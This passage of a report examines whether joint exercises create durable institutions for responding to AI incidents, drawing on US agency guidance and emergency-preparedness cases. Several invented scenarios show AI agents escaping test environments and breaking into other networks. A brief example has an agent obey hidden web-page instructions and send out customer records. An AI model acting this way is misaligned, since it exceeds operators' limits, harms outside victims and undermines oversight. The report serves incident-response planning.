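# Whether joint exercises held before an AI incident create lasting institutions for responding to one

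## What joint exercises are and what counts as a durable institution

In a joint exercise, organisations that would have to handle an emergency together rehearse their response. Health departments rehearse epidemics with hospitals, and banks rehearse cyberattacks with their supervisors. The US government held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, led the session, which lasted four hours according to CISA.

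Organisers usually want a joint exercise to improve the response to a real incident, which may come years later, when many of the participants have changed jobs. For the exercise to help then, something must remain after those people leave, such as a duty to report or a desk staffed at night. The question is whether exercises create such arrangements or leave behind only trained people and documents.

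### How an exercise runs

The main American guidance is the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). It lists seven types of exercise, each either discussion-based or operations-based, according to CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*. In a discussion-based exercise, people talk through existing plans or work out new ones. The tabletop is the most common form, according to Campus Safety's *Exercises*.

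In an operations-based exercise, people carry out response tasks. A drill covers a single task, such as shutting down a computer system. In a functional exercise, staff run their command centre and respond to simulated messages. In a full-scale exercise, crews and equipment go to a site. A photograph in Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* shows a smoke machine simulating a leak of ammonia vapour.

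HSEEP recommends progressing from simple types of exercise to complex ones over several years. Most AI exercises have been single tabletops, which are an early step in that progression.

In an invented example of a tabletop exercise, a country's cyber agency invites 30 people from three AI developers, a cloud company and the health ministry. The planners' first step is to set an objective. They want to find out whether a developer whose AI agent (a system that acts by itself towards a goal) has entered somebody else's network can reach both the victim and the agency within an hour. They then write a scenario to suit the objective and divide it into stages. CISA publishes ready-made scripts of this kind. Its *Electricity Subsector CTEP Situation Manual* (2025) has two modules, extra discussion questions and blanks for the sponsor's name and the exercise title.

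On the day, the facilitator reads out the first stage. An engineer has noticed that an agent left running overnight in an evaluation sent traffic to an address outside the test network. The participants argue for 40 minutes about whom the engineer should tell and who has the authority to stop the run. The facilitator then reveals that the address belongs to a hospital group whose booking system has slowed down, and that a journalist is on the phone. The participants discover that the developer and the agency each expected the other to warn the hospital group, and that the agency's out-of-hours number leads to a general mailbox.

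Organizers hold information back until the second stage so that participants decide with as little knowledge as they would have in a real incident. People who know the whole story from the start tend to plan backwards from the ending.

A debrief follows, in which participants say what went well and badly and the evaluators compare notes. The evaluators work from guides that list the tasks to watch for. According to guidance on the website of NACCHO, the association of US county and city health officials, these guides are "not meant as report cards", so an exercise seldom yields a score that can be compared with the previous year's. The host then writes an after-action report with an improvement plan. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, this document records strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions, which organisations then carry out. In the invented case,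 the main corrective action is to open a 24-hour duty desk by December, and the agency's head of operations is responsible for doing so.

NACCHO's guidance calls the report and plan the final product of an exercise. *HSEEP Volume III*, an older volume of the federal guidance, puts the drafting of the report at step 4 and improvement planning at steps 5 to 8. Any real institution has to come out of those later steps, through ordinary budgeting and lawmaking, and often from people who did not take part in the exercise.

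### Two definitions of an AI incident

What lasts after an exercise also depends on the kind of event it rehearses. US agencies have used two definitions that cover different events.

JCDC wrote the earlier definition for the playbook it prepared around its 2024 exercises. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, quotes it as a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. Such an incident is an event that, without lawful authority, damages or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or creates, or of the information stored on them. The AI system is the target of the attack. The slides give as examples model theft, training data poisoning, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model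 will read.

The later definition comes from an October 2026 document by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. A footnote adds that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

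Suppose an attacker hides a command on a web page, and an agent obeys it and sends out customer records. JCDC's definition plainly covers this, but the 2026 definition does not, because it is limited to "uninstructed" behavior and the agencies count an adversary's instructions as instructions. Now suppose an agent told to solve a puzzle inside a closed test environment finds a way out and breaks into another company's server. That is a control incident, and for the other company it is also a cybersecurity incident. It fits JCDC's definition badly, since nobody attacked the developer's model and the server may have no AI on it.

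A control incident need not involve hacking or even harm. The agencies give unauthorised payments as an example, include events that affect nobody outside the operator, and add a category of near-misses. A criminal getting a chatbot's help with a biological weapon falls under neither definition. Raunak and Cihon propose a separate category for such cases, "AI-induced incidents", which covers harm from misuse and malfunction.

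The difference affects who should take part in an exercise. An incident under JCDC's definition calls for corporate security teams, who are used to hunting intruders. A control incident may start inside a developer's own training run, and the people who can stop it are the ones running it. Control incidents also involve different reporting lines. According to the National Law Review's summary of the 2026 practices, developers should first make any legally required cyber reports to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily send details of the agent's behaviour to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Contacts made in an exercise based on JCDC's definition may therefore be the wrong ones for a control incident.

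"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which here means the same thing as "artificial intelligence", though it suggests something more capable. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

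The executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI for now, so "AI control incident" and "SI control incident" mean the same thing. It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to send him draft legislation with a new definition, according to the full text printed in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* paraphrases the existing definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which is broad enough that it would probably include a spam filter. The order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

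NIST's AI centre appears as CAISI in Raunak and Cihon's slides of May 2026 and as CAISSI in the October document. It is the same centre with a new name, so anyone counting institutions should not record CAISSI as a body founded that autumn.

### Five things an exercise can leave behind

At minimum, an exercise builds the skills of the individuals who take part. The engineer in the invented tabletop exercise now knows whom to tell and has thought about when to stop a run. That knowledge fades without practice, and the organization loses it when the engineer leaves.

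Working contacts are even more fragile because they depend on two people. Suppose one person in five changes jobs each year, independently of the others. The chance that a trained person is still in post after three years is 0.8³, or about 51%. A contact survives only if both people stay, which has a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reorganisation can break the contact even sooner by giving either person different duties.

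Documents can remain in use after the staff who wrote them leave. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* lists operating procedures, emergency plans and mutual aid agreements among the possible products of a workshop, and an AI playbook is a similar product. These documents stop being useful if nobody maintains them, because telephone numbers go out of date and the people who replace a playbook's writers may not know it exists. A signed agreement is more durable than a playbook because it binds organisations rather than the individuals who attended, but somebody still has to renew it.

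A repeating exercise programme can repair the first three, because new staff take part, meet their counterparts and find the telephone numbers that no longer work. The weak point is funding. Exercises are easy to cut because nobody outside notices a missed year, and a programme with a single host organisation also ends if the host loses interest.

A standing body has a mandate, named staff or members, and resources between incidents. It can survive the departure of all its founders. A change of government is a greater danger, because new ministers can close the body, merge it into another or leave its posts empty. An executive decision can abolish a body created by an earlier one. Abolishing a body established by statute usually takes a vote of the legislature, although a government can deprive it of resources without one. A body funded by members' fees is less vulnerable to elections, but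 it loses income if members stop paying.

In this report, a durable institution is an arrangement that keeps working after its founders have left and its first budget has run out. Standing bodies and repeating programmes can meet that standard. A document meets it only if an organisation has a duty to maintain it and act on it. Skill and personal contacts don't meet it, however useful they are in the first year or two.

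### Testing whether an exercise caused anything

Five questions help sort the cases. Did the outcome come after the exercise? Do records trace it to the exercise? Is there another possible cause, such as a real incident or a new law? Did the outcome survive changes of staff and funding? Has anyone used it in a real event? The first three questions concern causation and the other two concern durability, and an institution can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

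An agency may hold an exercise to test something it has already decided to create. For example, the second JCDC exercise tested a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. That exercise may have improved the playbook, but it cannot have been the reason for writing it.

Many after-action reports are never published, and CISA's electricity manual comes with handling instructions under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a document. A missing public record is therefore weak evidence that an exercise had no effect. A record that does exist is much stronger evidence, particularly if it was written before anyone had a success to claim.

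The hardest part of showing that an exercise created an institution is ruling out other causes. An incident or a law may have prompted the institution, or the same worry may have led to both the exercise and the institution. An industry that takes a threat seriously is likely to hold exercises and to found institutions, and it might have founded the institutions anyway. The best check is a comparison with a similar place that had no exercise, but one is seldom available.

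An invented sequel to the invented tabletop can show how the test works. The exercise took place in March, and the after-action report recommended the duty desk in May. In July an agent from one of the three developers actually got into a hospital network. Parliament created the desk in November, with 12 staff. Two years later a new government cut its budget by a third, and the director and seven others left. In the fourth year another developer called at two in the morning about an agent that had escaped its test environment, and the duty officer reached the victim within 40 minutes.

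The desk opened after the exercise, so the exercise could have led to it, but the records are mixed. The minister's speech to parliament mentioned only the hospital break-in, while the form that duty officers fill in for each call cites the May report and copies its questions from it. The break-in is a strong rival cause. A neighbouring country that had held no exercise also opened a desk after a similar break-in, though it took 11 months instead of four. The first country's desk survived the loss of most of its staff and a third of its money, and it worked when a developer needed it.

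On this evidence, the desk is a durable institution that would probably have existed without the exercise. The exercise seems to have contributed the call form and perhaps got the desk set up some months sooner, though a single comparison is weak evidence for the time saved. The contact list from the same afternoon was less durable. By the fourth year, 22 of the 30 people on it had moved on, and nobody had updated it.

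## What participants learn, whom they meet and how long it lasts

In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester held two exercises for a mass-casualty attack. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. Some of the staff who came in that night had rehearsed a very similar event in March. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, used the coincidence to study what exercises contribute to a real response. Researchers seldom get that chance because such attacks are rare and unpredictable.

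### The Manchester exercises

Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was operations-based. Staff responded in real time to a simulated bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport, sent 187 imaginary patients to hospitals and planned their treatment. Both exercises used a draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

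The researchers surveyed staff between August and December 2017 and received 86 replies. Of these, 79 came from people who had responded to the Arena bombing and the rest from responders to two attacks in London. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, 13 of whom had taken part in an exercise.

In the survey, people who had taken part in exercises and people who had not rated the response almost identically. The 18 measures included how well they had performed, how clear their roles had been and how well their organisation had communicated. Only one measure differed clearly between the groups. Those who had exercised rated their own training higher, at 3.61 on average against 3.06 (p = 0.001), and the difference is probably not a fluke of testing 18 things at once. They rated their own performance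 at 4.06 against 3.94, a gap that could easily be chance, and 92% of them said their main role had been clear, against 90% of the other group.

The interviews were much more favourable. One interviewee said that ambulance control did not have to ring hospitals to ask how many patients they could take, because the hospitals already knew. Another said that nobody would have chosen to use the draft plan that night without the confidence gained from Socrates. A third had learned to keep space in the operating theatre for head injuries and believed that this saved lives. Others credited the exercises with improving the blood supply and the movement of patients through the hospital.

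The mismatch has two plausible explanations. The first is that the benefits spread to colleagues who had missed the exercises. Interviewees said these colleagues were glad to work beside people who had attended, which would raise both groups' ratings and hide the difference between them. Written plans also helped both groups. 93% of those who had exercised and 92% of those who had not said their organisation's major incident plan was useful, and 79% of each group said they had followed it. The second explanation is that people who volunteer for an interview about exercises tend to favour exercises and credit them with things experienced staff would have done anyway.

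Skryabina and colleagues go too far in calling their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, because their data consist entirely of what staff said about themselves and their organisations, and they did not compare patients' outcomes. Three of the five authors also worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England, which had helped to test the plan, although they were not on the teams that delivered the exercises. The most convincing part of the study is the account of how the draft plan came into use, because it concerns a specific decision and gives a reason for it.

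The type of exercise may have mattered too. Of the 20 respondents who had attended only Socrates, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only the tabletop. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the tabletop was aimed at commanders, while most respondents had hands-on roles. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a tabletop on an AI incident would help as much as Socrates seems to have.

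One interviewee, who had to set up a control room, panicked for a couple of minutes before finding an action card, a sheet that lists the tasks for a role, and then followed the training. The interviewee could not say whether the night would have gone as well if it had come six months after the exercise. Skryabina and colleagues write that whether the learning lasts "is not known".

### Four levels of evidence, and how few studies reach the upper ones

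The Manchester researchers sorted their findings with a model by Donald Kirkpatrick, which trainers use to evaluate courses. It has four levels:

1. Reaction: whether participants were satisfied with the training.
2. Learning: what knowledge or skills they gained.
3. Behaviour: what they did differently afterwards.
4. Results: what difference this made to the organisation's work or to the people it serves.

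The engineer in the invented tabletop exercise might call the afternoon worthwhile (reaction) and remember that somebody has to warn the hospital group (learning). If an agent escapes the following spring, the engineer might ring the hospital at once (behaviour), and the hospital might then keep its booking system running (result). The levels describe how far an effect reaches but don't measure how long it lasts, so an exercise could do well on all four and still leave nothing behind after three years.

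Most research stops at the first two levels. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after a pandemic tabletop in several countries, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency. This is a reaction recorded at the end of the exercise, and people who have just given up a day to an exercise can be expected to say that it helped.

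*Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of full-scale exercises. Fifteen assessed learning and seven assessed participants' reactions. Only one looked at behaviour and results in a real emergency, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise. The studies of learning often used more than participants' opinions, with evaluators timing tasks or checking whether responders had sorted casualties correctly. But evaluators generally did this during the exercise itself, and only two studies tested people before and after, so a good score may reflect skills that participants already had.

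Follow-up after the first weeks is almost as rare. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 papers. Judging by the review's descriptions of their methods, two clearly checked on participants later, and a third used a follow-up interview whose timing the review does not give. One of the two was a trial in Haiti with interviews three and seven months later, but it tested a three-day course for 480 local residents, so it has little bearing on agencies that must work together. The other sent a delayed survey to health officials from four Latin American countries. Mahdi and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a long-term benefit to public health preparedness. Because so few studies looked for one, the lack of evidence is little indication of whether such a benefit exists.

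Other reviews found much the same. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) included 15 studies, one of which surveyed participants again after one month and six months. The review was meant to gather advice on designing exercises, so it may have left out some follow-up research. The largest review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), covered 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence straight afterwards, but only "a few" studies reported long-term effects on working practices or on real responses. These reviews overlap, so adding up their totals would count some studies twice.

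### How quickly training fades

Researchers have hardly measured how much people forget after joint exercises, so the closest evidence comes from emergency medicine courses, where they can test the same people repeatedly. *Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs* is a systematic review of courses that teach health workers to revive newborn babies. Up to six months after the course, about 75% of studies that measured knowledge and 70% of those that measured skills still found an improvement over the level before the course. After more than a year, the figures were about 60% and 55%, though only five studies followed people for that long. Skills declined substantially in five studies where staff had no refresher training or other continuing support.

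How quickly people forget their training depends heavily on the task. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skills in defibrillation and emergency airway management decline four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts for a year. Results also differ between similar courses. *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care* describes a British randomised trial in which staff kept their knowledge for 12 months, and another trial in which the gains had disappeared by six months.

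These findings apply only partly to AI incidents. Reviving a baby is a physical skill that needs practice, whereas an engineer who has forgotten which agency to call can look it up, provided the list is current. The engineer may still lose the habit of thinking about the call early enough. A reasonable guess is that much of the benefit of a single exercise fades within a year or so, but nobody has measured this for AI incidents, and the true period could be much shorter or longer.

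### How exercises build contacts and trust

Organisations that respond to the same emergency often know little about each other. *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, by Carlström, Berlin and colleagues, summarises a 2004 study by Perry, which found that police officers had little confidence in how fire departments organised themselves and that ambulance staff had only a vague idea of how the police ran an incident. Both problems eased after the services exercised together. People with the same employer can also know little about each other. A Manchester interviewee said that many staff in their huge hospital never saw each other and had no idea what the others did.

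In an exercise, participants learn what the other organisation can do and what it will ask for, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. They also learn names, swap phone numbers and see how particular people handle bad news. Seeing this matters to an AI developer deciding whether to tell an agency about an embarrassing failure before the facts are clear, because the developer needs some idea of what the agency will do with the information.

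Attending the same exercise does not guarantee any of this. Carlström and colleagues pooled Scandinavian studies of collaboration exercises, in which police, ambulance crews, coastguards and others practise working across organisational boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 477 participants, who all answered the same questionnaire, gave an average of 3.54 for learning and 3.64 for usefulness in real work. Most said they had learned something about the other organisations, but they thought the exercises were more valuable for commanders than for staff in the field. These scores are modest for a questionnaire that measures only opinions. Every study in the pool also shared at least one author with the review, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

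Carlström and colleagues attribute the modest scores partly to participants happily carrying out their usual tasks but becoming passive when something unfamiliar comes up. Each organisation then practises its own job next to the others. Berlin and Carlström studied a different format, the three-level collaboration exercise, which makes participants take on parts of each other's work and try several strategies, with seminars for discussion. It scored a little higher, at 3.78 for learning and 3.72 for usefulness. *The impact of the three-level collaboration exercise on collaboration and leadership* reports a later test of the format with 40 people in a hospital evacuation exercise. The share who rated collaboration on command and control as good rose from about 10% before the exercise to 58% after it, though these are again participants' own ratings.

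Trust also depends on how leaders run the session. Swedish Defence University's *Leadership and trust crucial for successful crisis exercises* (2025) reports on a study of exercises between civilian and military organisations. The main obstacles to cooperation were weak leadership, too few chances to exchange knowledge and low psychological safety, which broadly means that people did not feel free to admit mistakes or ask basic questions. Low psychological safety could be a serious problem in an AI exercise, where a developer may sit beside its competitors and a regulator that could fine it.

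There is some evidence that people use these relationships in real emergencies. On the night of the Arena bombing, one member of staff arrived to find people from Exercise Socrates already there: "we looked at each other and went, okay, we've done this". Countries that had taken part in regional exercises together said the exercises had improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. *Prehospital management provided by medical on-scene commanders in tunnel incidents* reports that ambulance commanders in Oslo who had managed road tunnel accidents described cooperation with the police and fire brigade as vital. They said their trust in the other services came partly from bonds formed outside working hours.

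All of this evidence is testimony, and none of these sources reports how many calls went through contacts made in an exercise or compares them with calls between strangers. The Oslo case also differs from AI because police, fire and ambulance crews regularly meet at accidents, so their ordinary work maintains the relationships that an exercise adds to. An engineer at an AI developer and an official at a cyber agency may have no reason to speak again after an exercise until there is an incident.

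### What staff turnover does to contacts

A contact can also be lost when somebody changes jobs. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 23 Iranian health managers, identifies frequent turnover and a failure to pass knowledge on to new managers as barriers to successful exercises.

If 20% of the people on each side leave each year, as assumed earlier for illustration, only about 26% of paired contacts last three years. The share still intact after t years is 0.8²ᵗ, which gives 64% after one year and 41% after two. With 10% leaving each year, 53% of pairs last three years, and with 30% leaving, only 12% do.

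A single pair has a 26% chance of surviving for three years. With three separate pairs between the same two organisations, the chance that at least one survives that long is about 60%, provided people leave independently of each other. A reorganisation that moves the whole team would break all three at once.

Repeating the exercise helps more. If everyone who currently holds a post attends an annual exercise, it restores every broken pair, so the share of working contacts never falls below 64% and averages about 81% over the year. With an exercise every three years, the average is about 55%. But attendance is rarely perfect. If each annual exercise repairs only half of the broken pairs, the share eventually cycles between 74% just after an exercise and 47% just before the next.

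A duty desk with a fixed number doesn't decay in this way, because callers need to reach the desk, not a particular person. When a duty officer leaves, the agency replaces them and the number stays the same. The chance of getting an answer at two in the morning depends on staffing that night, however many years have passed since the exercise. The desk can still fail if the agency stops paying for the night shift or if developers don't know it exists.

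The distribution plan in Manchester worked similarly. It already set how many patients each hospital would take, so ambulance control did not need to know anybody there. But neither a plan nor a desk can supply personal trust. A developer may tell a duty officer the minimum and tell a familiar official much more, so an agency with a desk still has a reason to hold exercises. The exercises then serve a narrower purpose, and losing a few contacts between exercises does less harm.

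### The case for a temporary benefit

An exercise can be useful even if its effects wear off. The Manchester attack came two months after the staff's training, so the training did not need to last for years. The exercises were worth holding if they gave even a few staff the confidence to use a better plan that night, whether or not they led to a lasting institution.

Exercises also take little staff time. A four-hour tabletop with fifty people takes 200 working hours, plus the organisers' time, which is far less than staffing a desk around the clock for a year. An exercise can take place within weeks, while a new body may have to wait for a budget or a law. During that wait, having a few dozen people who know whom to call is much better than having none. AI also changes so quickly that some of what participants learn would soon be out of date even if they remembered it perfectly.

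The value of a temporary benefit depends mostly on how often incidents happen. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the benefit lasts six months and incidents occur at random. If they average one every two years, the chance of at least one within those six months is about 22%, which easily justifies spending an afternoon on an exercise. At one every 20 years, the chance falls to about 2.5%, and a single exercise is a poor way to prepare.

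The strongest objection to joint exercises is that participants may remain confident after their skills have faded. People leave an exercise feeling better prepared, and their managers may treat the problem as solved and put off paying for overnight staff. An organisation can guard against this by setting a date after which the exercise no longer counts as evidence of readiness, and by testing the contact phone numbers before then.

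## How findings become corrective action, and where they stall

Skills and contacts fade, so an exercise has a lasting effect only if an organisation changes something afterwards, which often doesn't happen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) lists 13 key exercises on outbreaks and pandemics that British authorities held between 2003 and 2018. It concludes that officials wrote down many of the lessons but then forgot them or failed to act on them.

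### The steps from debrief to retest

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) describes a cycle of managing a programme, designing, holding and evaluating an exercise, and planning improvements. In practice, after the exercise ends, a finding has to make it through the debrief, the after-action report and the improvement plan, and then it needs an owner, a deadline, money and a retest.

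Participants in a debrief can describe only the problems that the scenario exposed. Exercise Alice, held in London in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. Exercise Cygnus, eight months later, simulated an influenza pandemic already in its seventh week. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody in the health department or Public Health England looked at both exercises and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

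The after-action report should explain why a problem arose. NDLTCA's *Session 23 Handout* (2023), training material from a long-term care association in North Dakota, reproduces the HSEEP template. Under that template, writers state the gap without recommending anything, analyse its root cause, and leave the corrective action for the improvement plan. In the invented tabletop exercise, the gap was that the agency's out-of-hours number led to a general mailbox. The agency may have had no money for night staff, or it may have had a night team and published the wrong number. If the report recommends a duty desk before establishing the cause, the agency may spend money on one when it only needed to correct the number on its web page.

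Findings also stall when the people who would act on them don't see the report. England's Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court. The association learned of Exercise Alice in autumn 2022, through the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed councils' planning.

HSEEP's improvement plan template sorts corrective actions into planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. Planning actions are tempting because an organisation can finish them by writing a document. The British authorities wrote long plans and guidance instead of building the infrastructure to deal with an outbreak, and often failed to keep even the documents up to date.

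Each action then needs an owner. Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, and the health department, which had commissioned the exercise, was responsible for assigning them but did not. One was a briefing paper on South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, during which the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. Nobody completed the paper, although it would have taken an official a few weeks at most, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failure well. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that understanding the Asian response earlier might have helped it start building testing systems sooner.

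To try to prevent this, FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2021) assigns senior leaders to facilitate and direct improvement planning. But senior leaders also move on, and their successors inherit tasks they did not choose.

A deadline has little force if the host can extend it without outsiders noticing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry therefore recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The plan should name the body responsible for each step, which would let outsiders see when a body had missed its date.

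Funding is the easiest step to leave out. The standard HSEEP improvement plan has columns for the responsible organisation, a contact, a start date and a completion date, but none for the cost or the source of funds. The agency in the invented case could complete the form and still have nobody to answer the phone at night. Its head of operations would then have to compete for money in the next budget, using the break-in simulated in the exercise as the main argument.

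Finally, a new exercise should test whether the remedy works. If nobody has applied the remedy, the exercise will only show the same problem again. British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly raised concerns about testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and the capacity of hospitals and social care.

Most findings could stall even where no single step looks especially weak. If a finding had an 85% chance of getting through each of the seven steps, and the steps were independent, only about 32% of findings would get through all seven. The real chances are unknown and the steps are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative.

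### Exercise Cygnus before COVID-19

Cygnus is unusually well documented because a public inquiry later obtained the minutes, letters and progress tables. It ran for three days in October 2016 and centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee. More than 950 people took part, from the health department, 12 other departments, the devolved nations, the health service, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. In the scenario, the pandemic affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths.

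The main finding was that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The exercise report set out 22 detailed lessons. One concerned the health service's plan to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a great deal of support to receive them.

Ministers discussed Exercise Cygnus in a National Security Council subcommittee in February 2017. Prime Minister Theresa May noted that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. But the ministers did not refer to the exercise's main conclusion, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. They agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry the work forward,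 but the board's April 2017 work plan included none of these three commitments.

Two senior departments led the board, which had a list of tasks and a deadline of early 2018. But in August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, wrote that too few resources had been committed to the programme. In April 2018, after the deadline had passed, two ministers told colleagues that a lot had been achieved but more remained to do, and promised another update in early 2019.

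The ministerial subcommittee did not meet again after February 2017. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the contingency plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Its members agreed in November 2019 that it needed reinvigorating, but they did not meet again until 23 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading.

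The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation* reproduces part of a progress table dated 26 June 2020, in which 14 of the 22 lessons were incomplete. That is a completion rate of 36% more than three and a half years after the exercise. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22, or 64%, by the time the pandemic arrived, even though its own board had stopped meeting for about seven months. Officials may have judged completion differently, so the gap between the two rates may be smaller than it looks.

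Several witnesses blamed Yellowhammer for the delay. It did take staff away, and Northern Ireland paused its work on surge guidance throughout 2019 because of it. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway, and the dates support that conclusion. Hammond reported the lack of resources in August 2017 and the deadline passed in early 2018, but she said the big increase in no-deal planning came in the few months before November 2018. Urgent work often displaced preparation. A Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had made the office reprioritise, so an improvement plan that depends on a few quiet years is likely to fail.

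Delay in one government also caused delay in another. The Welsh readiness board seems to have believed it should wait for the UK board to update the 2011 national influenza strategy. The UK board never finished the update, so the Welsh board did not complete its work either.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry argues that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had properly implemented the lessons of past exercises. That is convincing for social care and the fitting of protective masks, which Cygnus had covered, but less so for the first weeks of the pandemic. The Cygnus scenario began in week seven, so participants never practised stopping the virus. No exercise in any of the four nations had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdown, so a government could have completed all 22 Cygnus lessons and still lacked a testing system.

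### Hurricane Pam, Crimson Contagion and Northern Rock

In July 2004, 13 months before Hurricane Katrina, FEMA and Louisiana held the Hurricane Pam exercise in Baton Rouge. About 300 federal, state and local officials worked through a scenario in which a slow-moving storm flooded New Orleans, and the planners estimated that it would kill more than 60,000 people. Their main finding was that many residents would not get out beforehand, and that the authorities had no adequate plan to rescue, treat and shelter so many people.

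*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House of Representatives committee's report on Katrina, concluded that officials had not fully implemented Pam's lessons. Pam has no completion rate to compare with that of Cygnus, because its main product was a draft plan that officials were supposed to keep developing. Money was short, and planners were still holding follow-up workshops in the summer of 2005. The follow-up work therefore stalled partway, between the improvement plan and the funding to carry it out. The exercise had also concentrated on what would happen after the storm and largely left out the evacuation beforehand, which was one of the worst failures during Katrina.

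Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of neglected findings than its reputation suggests. In 2019 the US health department led this series of exercises, which ended with a four-day functional exercise in August. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states, 87 hospitals and many local health bodies and companies. They rehearsed their response to a fictional influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The department's after-action report found confusion about which federal agency was in charge, unclear sources of funding and too little domestic production of protective equipment.

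All three problems reappeared in 2020, but the final report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. Five months is enough time to settle who leads a response, so the government can fairly be blamed for leaving that unclear, but it is not enough to build factories. The number of recommendations completed by then would be weak evidence of whether the department intended to carry them out.

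In the years before 2007, Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised banks, rehearsed the failure of a bank. By 2004 they knew that their arrangements for handling one needed improvement, according to the National Audit Office's report *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Britain had no special legal regime for taking control of a failing bank while protecting its depositors, and its insurance scheme covered only the first £2,000 of a deposit in full. The Treasury did not treat reform as a priority while banks appeared healthy.

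Customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock in September 2007, and the government stopped the run after three days by guaranteeing deposits. The authorities had known for about three years that they lacked a permanent regime for failing banks. Parliament passed one in February 2009, within 18 months of the run. The exercises may have helped officials know what the law should contain, but the bank's collapse is the more likely reason Parliament found time for it. The Audit Office did not publish a list of exercise recommendations that could be used to calculate what share were carried out.

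The organisations in these cases stalled for different reasons. FEMA and Louisiana were still working when the storm arrived, the US health department had hardly finished writing its report, and the British Treasury had years to act but chose to do other things. Only the Treasury case shows a host neglecting a known problem for a long time. Cygnus is the most similar of the other cases.

### How often organisations finish the work

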